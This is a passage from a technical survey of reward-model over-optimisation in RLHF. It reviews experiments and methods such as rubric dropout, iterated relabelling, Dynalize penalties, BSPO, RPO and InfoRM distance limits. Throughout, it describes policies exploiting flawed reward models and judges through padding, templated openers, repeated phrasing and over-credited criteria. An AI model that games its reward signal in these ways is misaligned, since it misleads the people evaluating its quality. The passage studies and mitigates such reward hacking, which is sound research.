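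Raychev and colleagues tested whether this helps in policy training. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs, and they used it as the gold judge. They then trained smaller judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 21,800 further pairs labelled by the gold judge. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output a verdict. Reasoning judges wrote an assessment first and were trained using GRPO, with a reward for the correct verdict.

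The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned from the pairs where the two verdicts did not cancel out. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the team used its verdicts to calculate an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses.

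Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on the fixed story pairs at every size, but policies trained with them were usually worse. The table gives the difference between the best ratings achieved with each kind of judge. Positive numbers favour the answer-only judge.

| Policy | Judge | Difference in best rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
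| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average difference is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the recorded comparisons, so a second training run could differ by more.

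The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the same language model as judge, but without preference training, scored 542. More training could also make a reasoning judge worse at training policies. A judge checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

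These results don't show that reasoning itself causes the harm. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, and the gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared some biases with the answer-only judges. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side's in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of these settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line and the gold judge still rated them highly, so the gold judge may itself have been exploitable.

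Judge size had a more consistent effect. In a trend fitted across the 16 matched runs, doubling the judge's parameters added 136 rating points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, going from 8 to 14 billion judge parameters still helped with an answer-only judge but slightly lowered the best rating with a reasoning judge.

### Combining specialist judges

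A general reward model has to judge mathematics, code, safety and ordinary conversation, which call for different kinds of reasoning. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning judge trained on several subjects at once was worse in each than a specialist in that subject. They also point out that a reward for the final verdict is the same whether the judge reached it by sound assessment or by luck.

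Their method first trains a separate judge for mathematics, code and safety. A new general judge then writes its own assessments, and the specialist for the subject provides feedback on every token. The feedback is

log(specialist's probability of the token) − log(general judge's probability of it).

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the general judge gives it 0.3, the feedback is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. The team also gives each subject equal weight where necessary, because mathematics assessments are long and would otherwise supply 63% of the tokens.

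With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the general judge performed almost as well as the specialists and sometimes better. Giving the specialists written criteria for each subject raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, but it also lengthened the assessments from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, which increased the computation per judgement by about a quarter.

Transfer to other subjects was mixed. On conversation, the new judge scored 61.0%, compared with 58.1% for the jointly trained model and 59.4% for the original model. On creative writing, it beat the jointly trained model by 5.3 points at choosing the best of several pieces, but scored lower at comparing two pieces (65.0% against 67.7%). Su and colleagues base their case on accuracy, which poorly predicted the results of policy training in Raychev and colleagues' experiment.

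### Written criteria can be over-optimised too

A language model judge can also use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. Because a rubric makes the standard explicit, it might leave less room for exploitation than a learned score.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, show that over-optimisation happens anyway. They trained Qwen3 models by GRPO on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 other medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, marked the responses.

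For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. Since both judges applied the same criteria to the same responses, the gap comes from criteria on which the training judge gave too much credit. A uniformly lenient judge would have produced a constant gap. The decline was steeper in a second experiment, on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in that run, every response reached the length limit.

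Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. Testing uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra computation because the judge marks all the criteria anyway.

Leaving out criteria at random makes some advantages less reliable than others, but it doesn't change which responses score higher on average. Suppose one response beats another only on a criterion with weight 4, and in a second pair, one response beats the other on four criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion independently has an even chance of staying in, the average lead is 2 in both cases, but its standard deviation is 2 in the first and 1 in the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal for being better in many ways than for a trick that satisfies one criterion.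 Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains the results.

The table gives the stronger judge's average score in per cent between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and policy size | Full rubric | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
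| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Leaving out part of the rubric hardly changed the best score during training, but the score still fell after its peak, only more slowly. In the largest science runs, it fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 with half of it left out. Leaving out 60% was too much, and in the medical runs it did slightly worse than using the full rubric.

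The medical gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Nearly every figure in the table comes from one run. When the team repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run that left out half the criteria, it scored 23.1, no better than the full rubric's 23.2. The science results for the largest policy are more convincing, because both dropout rates gave gains of more than six points.

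Rubrics often repeat a requirement. If three criteria require clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being kept, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups, so the requirement disappears half the time. This improved the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six settings. The largest gain is again uncertain, because it comes from the second pair of 4-billion-parameter medical runs, and in the first pair Block Dropout lowered the score by 1.1 points.

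Neither version changes the judge. At step 600 of the largest science runs, GPT-4o mini still gave credit that the stronger judge did not on 34.7% of all criteria, down from 43.4% with the full rubric. Varying the criteria makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but a response that misleads the judge about most of them will earn a high reward whichever remain.

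## Updating the reward model as the policy changes

The methods described so far train a reward model before policy training starts and rely on it to score unfamiliar responses correctly. Adv-RM retrains the reward model on an adversary's responses, but it also finishes before the real policy training starts. A developer can instead update the reward model's training data as the policy changes, so that the policy's responses are familiar to the reward model.

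Wahi's example with five outputs shows the appeal of collecting new labels as the policy changes. In pairs sampled from the base policy, only about 1 in 90 compares c, the best output, with d, which the proxy scores too highly. After optimisation at strength 20, about 1 pair in 5 does. Labelling 50 pairs from the optimised policy would therefore provide about nine of these comparisons, the same number as labelling 800 pairs from the base policy.

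The correction holds only for the policy that produced the new pairs, and further optimisation may lead the policy to produce responses that the correction doesn't cover. The new responses also need labels, which can come from new judgements, reweighted old judgements, the reward model's own scores, or another language model.

### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

In iterated RLHF, developers sample responses from the latest policy, collect preferences between them, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Bai and colleagues used this approach in 2022 because their reward model had seen too few high-scoring responses.

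*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* measures how much updating the reward model helps. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty weight of 0.0001, too small to restrain the policy much.

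In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at that divergence, whichever way the team combined the data from different rounds. Training the reward model only on the latest round's pairs used no more data than the first round, so the improvement must come from which responses the gold model labelled rather than how many. Pooling the pairs from all four rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data. When the team sampled from all the rounds and kept the total constant, the reward model did only slightly better than with the latest pairs alone.

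Results also depended on where the policy started each round, and restarting from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had become less varied, which left later training with few alternatives to reinforce, so a better reward model wasn't enough to undo what they had already learned.

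Improvement slowed after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy's rewards resembled the gold model's while the policy stayed near the labelled responses, then diverged again as the policy moved away from them. Each round thus extended the range over which the scores were reliable. These are very small models. Relabelling would also help less if the labels themselves favoured features such as padding.

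*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested much shorter rounds. It compared collecting all the labels in advance, retraining after every 25,600 labels, and updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. Both models were built on Gemma with 9 billion parameters, and a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices.

The most efficient version made small adjustments and chose which responses to label. It sampled 16 responses to each prompt, predicted the preferences between them with 100 small reward heads, and requested a label for the pair on which the heads disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The projected thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels is an extrapolation. Using disagreement to choose labels may be better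 than subtracting it from the reward, because a good response that the heads disagree about gets a label instead of a penalty.

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though they kept receiving labels on the current policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by changing the policy update. The update normally strengthens a response in proportion to its predicted chance of beating the other response in its pair, minus one half. They added a small positive constant to this signal. Because this fix didn't change the reward model, the collapse may not have been over-optimisation. The simulator that provided the labels also judged the final policies, so the experiment can't reveal errors in the simulator's preferences.

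### Giving old labels new weights

Fresh labels cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They multiply the loss on each preference pair by an importance weight,

w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the responses. On average, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. In the five-output example at strength 20, a pair of c and d has a weight of about 16, while a pair of a and b has a weight of almost zero.

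The weights matter when a reward model is too limited to fit every response well, because they make it fit the policy's current responses. Ackermann and colleagues show that without them, even unlimited data from the old policy can lead to the wrong compromise over which responses to fit well. But weights can't supply information that the data lacks. In the data set where every answer uses 40 words per fact, all the scoring rules fit every pair equally well, so no choice of weights would favour the right one.

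The method worked well in a toy problem where each response is a point on a plane and the reward model has only four hidden units. With ordinary training, the reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and true reward rose, then fell. Retraining the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

In language tasks, the weights become too extreme to use directly. If the current policy gives every token of two 50-token responses 1.2 times its old probability, w is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, and a few such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore cap the ratio and raise it to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed 1.01, and a pair that has become a billion times less likely still has a weight of about 0.98. Their language experiments are therefore very close to retraining with equal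 weights.

The policies still improved. With an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% with GRPO to 79.8%. Gains on chat prompts were only about three points. Retraining the reward model twice added 19% to the total running time.

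Much of the gain has another source. Each time they retrained the reward model, Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure drift from the current policy instead of the original one. They tested the changes separately on summarisation:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
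| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The other 4.2 may come from the retrained reward model, but each figure is from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment had standard deviations of two to three points. No comparison uses a reward model retrained with exactly equal weights, so these results don't show that the weighting itself helped. Retraining alone could help, because a new reward model makes somewhat different random errors, which could stop the policy from exploiting the old ones. Two further rounds raised the win rate to 74.9%, with almost no gain in the last.

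### Labels from the reward model's own scores

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, keeps the reward model up to date by letting it read the policy's hidden states. It adds an attention layer that uses the reward model's own hidden state, a summary of the prompt and response, to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states for the same text. The head then scores a mixture,

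ω · (original summary) + (1 − ω) · (summary informed by the policy),

where ω starts at 1 and falls during training. The original summary therefore dominates until the new layer has learned something useful.

After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sampled responses to each prompt as a preference pair. It trains only the attention layer and the head, so frequent updates take little compute. An extra loss term pushes one response to stand out from the rest of its group, because responses become similar late in training and their scores bunch together.

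With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6% under GRPO and from 28.4% to 34.5% under RLOO. Updating the head on its own labels without the policy's hidden states reached 32.0% under GRPO and 31.0% under RLOO. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4% under RLOO, worse than leaving the reward model unchanged, so the hidden states evidently carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

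Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, also train on self-generated labels, but base them on how each response compares with the average score of the current policy's responses to the same prompt. A second head on the reward model predicts this average. Responses that score well above it are labelled good and those well below it bad, and training pushes the two groups' scores further apart. The reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.7%.

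Both methods have difficulty with the reward model's confident errors. If the model overrates padding, a padded response gets the highest score and becomes the chosen response in the new pair, so training reinforces the mistake. Self-labelling can make a reward model more consistent, and R2M adds information from the policy, but neither brings in an outside judgement that padding is bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other and settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking.

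The results don't rule this out. It is encouraging that R2M's policies did better than ordinary ones on outside benchmarks, even though they earned more reward and drifted further from the reference model. But the benchmark scores are only for finished policies, so they don't show how quality changed during training.

### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, the method Baldo and colleagues developed, gets its outside judgement from another language model. It leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its score:

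reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that the response triggers).

Every five training steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and the penalties already in force. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above average for their prompt, since training discourages the others anyway. It describes each flaw precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single response. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second check rejects it if an existing penalty covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty takes effect each time. A smaller model then checks every training response against the whole list, and a penalty is dropped once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

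Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. The counselling reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences, and the creative-writing reward model from readers' preferences between stories. To measure quality independently of the reward models, they used MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

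| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize reached a higher peak than ordinary training in both tasks and lost much less afterwards, though quality still fell by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in creative writing. The higher peaks matter more in practice than the smaller declines, because a developer using ordinary training could avoid most of the decline by stopping early, but would still end up with a worse policy than Dynalize's.

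GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which might favour Dynalize. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same conversations, and Dynalize led late in training by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 when GLM 5.2 was the judge. About half of the lead comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural wording and avoiding repeated phrases and templates. Dynalize scored 3.66 on that criterion, and ordinary training scored 2.52. Dynalize also led on clinical accuracy, but by only 0.19 points.

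Dynalize penalised behaviours that the reward model had been encouraging. Under ordinary training, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize it grew too, until a penalty for it took effect. Other penalties covered asking several questions at once, repeating the user's words at length, and offering a menu of choices. By the end of ordinary training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 behaviours Dynalize had found, and the average reply showed more than four. Under Dynalize, the average was fewer than two.

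Some habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scores. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59% under ordinary training.

Baldo and colleagues also let the policy continue its own conversations with a simulated patient for up to four replies. The reward model then received the earlier replies as input, so it might have given repetition lower scores. Quality still peaked and then declined when no penalties were used, and several of the same behaviours appeared.

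Dynalize can penalise a behaviour only after it has appeared in several responses, and only if the language model identifies it as a flaw. Plausible but mistaken advice could go unpenalised. The penalties can also overlap despite the check for duplicates. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of how a technique works or why a symptom matters, so a reply could lose half a point several times for one passage. That might discourage explanations that a patient would find useful.

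### Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours

Dynalize produces a list of exploited behaviours with many examples of each, which a developer can use to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling. From the responses generated during training, they chose ones that triggered no penalty and that the original reward model scored in the top quarter. They paired each with a penalised response to the same prompt and labelled the unpenalised one as better. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so to train a new reward model.

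The new reward model ranked 78.61% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78.48% for the original. When they trained a policy on the new model's score alone, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The new model could still be over-optimised, and adding Dynalize to it again gave a better policy.

With the new reward model, Dynalize found 15 behaviours, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. Some are clearly new, such as very short, cold sign-offs and asking how an exercise felt before the user has tried it. The short sign-offs might be a side effect of the repair, since many of the original penalties concerned excess length. But at least six of the 15 closely match earlier ones. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same title, and long restatements of the user's words and unrequested clinical explanations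 also return. Retraining therefore left some of the old weaknesses in place, and the policy also found new ones. The second list gives no frequencies, so the old behaviours may have become rarer without disappearing.

How the new pairs were built may explain part of the failure. The preferred responses had to score highly under the original reward model, but the rejected ones did not. If that model also overrated a behaviour missing from the list, such as flattery, the preferred responses would tend to contain more of it, and training on the new pairs would lead the new reward model to favour it too. No psychologist compared the responses in the new pairs. Test accuracy barely changed, but this doesn't show whether the repair worked, because the test set may contain few examples of the listed behaviours.

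The experiment shows that a developer can identify 20 exploited behaviours, target them in a third of the training pairs, and still get a reward model that a policy over-optimises within 200 steps. This doesn't mean that retraining is futile in general, because the experiment covered only one round and one domain, and language models made the labels. In the iterated experiment with a gold labeller, results kept improving into the third round, but a single retraining still left substantial over-optimisation. One round would therefore be expected to fail in counselling whether or not further rounds would help. In a more informative test, psychologists would label the exploited responses, and researchers would retrain the reward model several times, measuring each time how far the policy can be optimised before quality falls.

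## Combining a better reward model with limits on the policy

Even a retrained reward model has errors that a policy can exploit, so developers usually also limit how far, or in which direction, the policy can move.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

In practice, developers usually apply the KL penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the deduction for each token as roughly

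τ · [log π(token | text so far) − log π₀(token | text so far)],

while the reward model's score arrives only once, at the end of the response. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the deduction is 1.1τ.

The usual argument for the KL penalty, which *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeats, is that the reward model was trained on responses like the reference model's and should be reliable near them. The penalty works in Wahi's example with five outputs, where it is 1.8τ for a policy that always gives c, the best output, 3.4τ for always giving d, and 5.3τ for always giving e. The reference model produces the overrated outputs least often, so they receive the largest penalties. But the penalty for e would have been just as large if its score of 1.00 had been accurate. A KL penalty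 discourages any change that makes the policy's responses less typical of the reference model, including improvements.

The choice of τ is therefore a compromise. A high value keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a low value permits "more aggressive reward optimization", in the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because training still maximises the same faulty reward, only over a smaller set of policies. It also notes that some developers who train reasoning models on rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty.

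Early stopping leaves the training objective unchanged and ends training before quality falls. The developer has to measure quality at several checkpoints, using human labels or a stronger judge rather than the reward model. Early stopping also ends training on every prompt at once, although quality may peak at different times on different prompts.

A simpler approach uses the proxy reward itself to limit the policy. Constrained PPO, a method from 2023, finds the proxy score at which quality began to fall in an earlier run, then trains a new policy while holding its score below that value. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with a gold model. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold as intended, but the gold reward kept changing. Quality can evidently differ considerably at the same proxy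 score, so a cap on the score is not a dependable limit.

### Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

Dai and colleagues propose a limit that depends on the reward model's training data instead of the reference model. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), adds a language-model head to the reward model and trains the head to predict the next token in the preference data. Let b(a | s) be the probability that this head gives to token a after the text s. If b(a | s) is zero, the data do not support token a after s, and any response containing a at that point counts as unsupported.

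They checked whether this distinction identifies the responses that a reward model misjudges. They paired each response that policies produced during training with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and compared the proxy's ranking with the gold model's. The proxy ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly when the responses were supported, about the same as on its test set, but only 58.1% when they were unsupported. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

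BSPO uses this information in the value function, which predicts the reward that will follow each token. If Q(s, a) is the predicted value of choosing token a after text s, each update sets

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ · average Q(s′, a′), if b(a | s) > 0

Q(s, a) = Q_min, otherwise.

Here s′ is the text with a added, a′ is the policy's next token, δ discounts later rewards, and Q_min is the lowest value possible. (A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an implementation has to treat very small values as zero.)

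Suppose that at some point in a response, two supported tokens lead to average scores of 1.2 and 0.8, and an unsupported one leads to text that the reward model scores at 5. Ordinary training would favour the unsupported token. If the reference model gives that token a probability of 1 in 1,000, a KL penalty with τ = 0.1 deducts at most 0.7 for choosing it, which is too little to change the ranking. BSPO gives the unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the other two values unchanged. A KL penalty strong enough to block the unsupported token would also restrict the choice between the supported ones.

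Dai and colleagues prove that idealised BSPO steadily improves the policy until it has the highest learned reward of any policy that uses only supported tokens. In the five-output example, if the preference data contained a, b and c but neither d nor e, such a policy would end at c, with a true reward of 0.90. But d makes up 3.5% of the base policy's outputs, so it would probably appear in a large data set. If the reward model still overrated d, the policy would end there, with a true reward of 0.40. Even on supported responses, the real proxy got about one pair in four wrong. Padding made of ordinary sentences may also count as supported, since each token is a likely continuation of the text before it.

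The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, three proxies of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter policy. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, and both proxy and gold reward kept rising. The alternatives were PPO with and without a KL penalty, constrained PPO, and two pessimistic ensembles of four reward models. Most of these methods over-optimised. When Dai and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, PPO's gold reward began to fall at KL distances where BSPO's was still rising.

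Dai and colleagues trained the reward models in these runs with a supervised text-generation loss as a regulariser, much as Yang and colleagues did in GRM, and used the same reward model architecture for every method. BSPO therefore combines a regularised reward model with limits on the policy, and ordinary PPO over-optimised reward models that had the same regularisation. In Yang and colleagues' own PPO runs, gold reward kept rising. The two results do not contradict each other, because the policies and reward models differed, but the protection that GRM's loss gave in one setting did not carry over fully to the other.

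BSPO has two further limitations. It assumes that the reward model captures preferences well on its training data, so it does not address biased labels. It may also fail on unfamiliar prompts, for which that data might not support any response.

### Assuming the worst that the data allow

Worst-case ensembles apply pessimism to a handful of reward models. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, consider every possible reward model at once and choose the policy by

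maximise over π, minimise over r:

η · [average r(x, y) − average r(x, y_b) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + preference loss of r.

The response y comes from the policy and y_b from a baseline. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the chosen responses in the preference data as the baseline. The weight η sets the degree of pessimism. The inner minimisation selects a reward model that scores the policy's responses low compared with the baseline's. A reward model that contradicts the data has a high preference loss, so the minimisation can lower a score much only where the data provide little evidence about it.

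Yang and colleagues derived GRM from nearly the same expression, with the minimisation over r on the outside. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the order makes no difference if the set of allowed reward models is suitably regular, for example convex. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex set, so the proof applies to them only as an approximation. Where GRM keeps a separate reward model, Liu, Lu and colleagues express the reward through the policy, as DPO does, and get a loss for the policy alone:

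DPO loss + ητ · average of −log π(y_b | x).

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss on good responses. They call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

An example with three responses shows why DPO needs the extra supervised term. Responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data contain one comparison, in which response 1 is preferred to response 2. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities and is lowest when response 2 has probability zero. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided between responses 1 and 3, so DPO may give the worthless response 3 a probability of one half. The supervised term pushes the probability of response 1 towards one.

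DPO's existing KL weight, τ, cannot solve this problem. Liu, Lu and colleagues show that τ changes only how strongly each preference pair affects the policy, whereas the supervised loss also changes the direction of the update.

They prove that the gap between their policy and any chosen competitor shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The data need to cover the competitor's responses, but not every bad response a policy might find. But the proof assumes that the true reward is among the reward models considered, and that annotators choose according to it. If annotators prefer padded responses, the method converges on a policy that pads. The constant in the bound also grows as (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 70 for R = 2 and 22,000 for R = 5.

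GPT-4 compared the two methods on 150 test prompts. RPO's win rate against DPO was 56% with a Mistral model and 54% with a Gemma model, but 150 prompts are too few to tell whether RPO is better. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% with Mistral and from 15.4% to 15.5% with Gemma. As direct evidence of less over-optimisation, Liu, Lu and colleagues report that the chosen responses kept a higher probability during training. The supervised loss is designed to raise that probability, so this result shows that the loss worked as intended but doesn't show that the policy's own responses were better. The policy also learns to copy flaws in the chosen responses, which are only better than the rejected responses they were paired with.

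### Why the two sides complement each other

A better reward model has fewer or smaller errors, and a limit on the policy makes the remaining ones less likely to matter. A new calculation based on Wahi's example illustrates this. Suppose retraining corrects the proxy score of e from 1.00 to its true value of 0.10 but leaves d overrated at 0.92. The table gives the average true reward at several strengths of optimisation. The last row shows the results if retraining also corrects d, from 0.92 to 0.40.

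| Reward model | Best stopping point | Strength 8 | Strength 20 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 0.67, near strength 6 | 0.651 | 0.398 | 0.10 |
| Only e corrected | 0.70, near strength 7 | 0.701 | 0.547 | 0.40 |
| Both d and e corrected | 0.90, with no limit | 0.851 | 0.899 | 0.90 |

Correcting e adds 0.05 to the true reward at strength 8, 0.15 at strength 20 and 0.30 without a limit. The correction helps more when the limit is weaker, because the policy then reaches e more often. But a single correction cannot replace the limit. With e corrected, unlimited optimisation leads to d and a true reward of 0.40, well below the 0.67 achieved by stopping at the right time with the original proxy. Correcting e and also stopping at the right time gives 0.70.

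The last row shows that once the proxy ranks c first, stopping at strength 8 gives up about 0.05 of true reward with no benefit. A developer without access to the true rewards cannot directly tell which row applies, so they have to base the limit on how reliable the reward model has proved.

### A limit based on the reward model's own representation

InfoRM, the reward model with a compressed hidden state, allows another kind of limit. Miao, Ding and colleagues compared where responses fall in this compressed representation before and after policy training. GPT-4 marked responses as hacked if they were highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. Across four language models and 15 data sets, the hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while the trained policy's normal responses stayed close to them.

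They measure the separation by Mahalanobis distance. If s is a response's compressed representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's responses, the distance is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This measures each shift relative to how much the starting model's responses normally vary in that direction. If the responses have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on the first axis and 5 on the second. Straight-line distance would be 0.5 for both shifts, and in a test with Llama 2 it did not separate hacked responses from normal ones.

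Information bottleneck latent regularisation (IBL) subtracts this distance from the reward, so the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − γ · D(x, y).

Unlike a KL penalty, IBL lets a policy change its phrasing freely, as long as the compressed representation still looks typical. The mean and covariance need computing only once, before policy training begins.

Miao and colleagues also derive IBL as a form of pessimism. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ · h of features h, and that the preference data confine the unknown weights θ to a region around the estimate θ̂. The lowest reward that any weights in the region give is

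θ̂ · h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

where B sets the size of the region. Measuring h from the mean μ instead of from zero turns the second term into the IBL penalty. The argument needs the preference data to have the same distribution as the starting model's responses, and InfoRM's actual score is a small network on top of the features instead of a weighted sum. So the claimed equivalence is with a simplified InfoRM.

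Compression also limits what the distance can detect. In the earlier data set, every answer uses 40 words per fact, so a one-fact answer of 120 words would be an extreme outlier if the representation recorded both the number of facts and the number of words. But the compression penalty discourages recording both, because either one alone predicts the labels. If the representation keeps only the word count, the padded answer looks like a normal three-fact answer.

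The same distance can serve as a warning signal. If the starting model's representations are normally distributed in K dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. With 128 dimensions, a typical response has a distance of about 11.3, and only 1% exceed about 13.0. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses beyond that 1% threshold. It should start near 1% and rise if the policy's responses become unusual for the starting model. Miao and colleagues remove the starting model's outliers before estimating the distribution, so the 1% is approximate and a sudden rise is more informative than the exact level.

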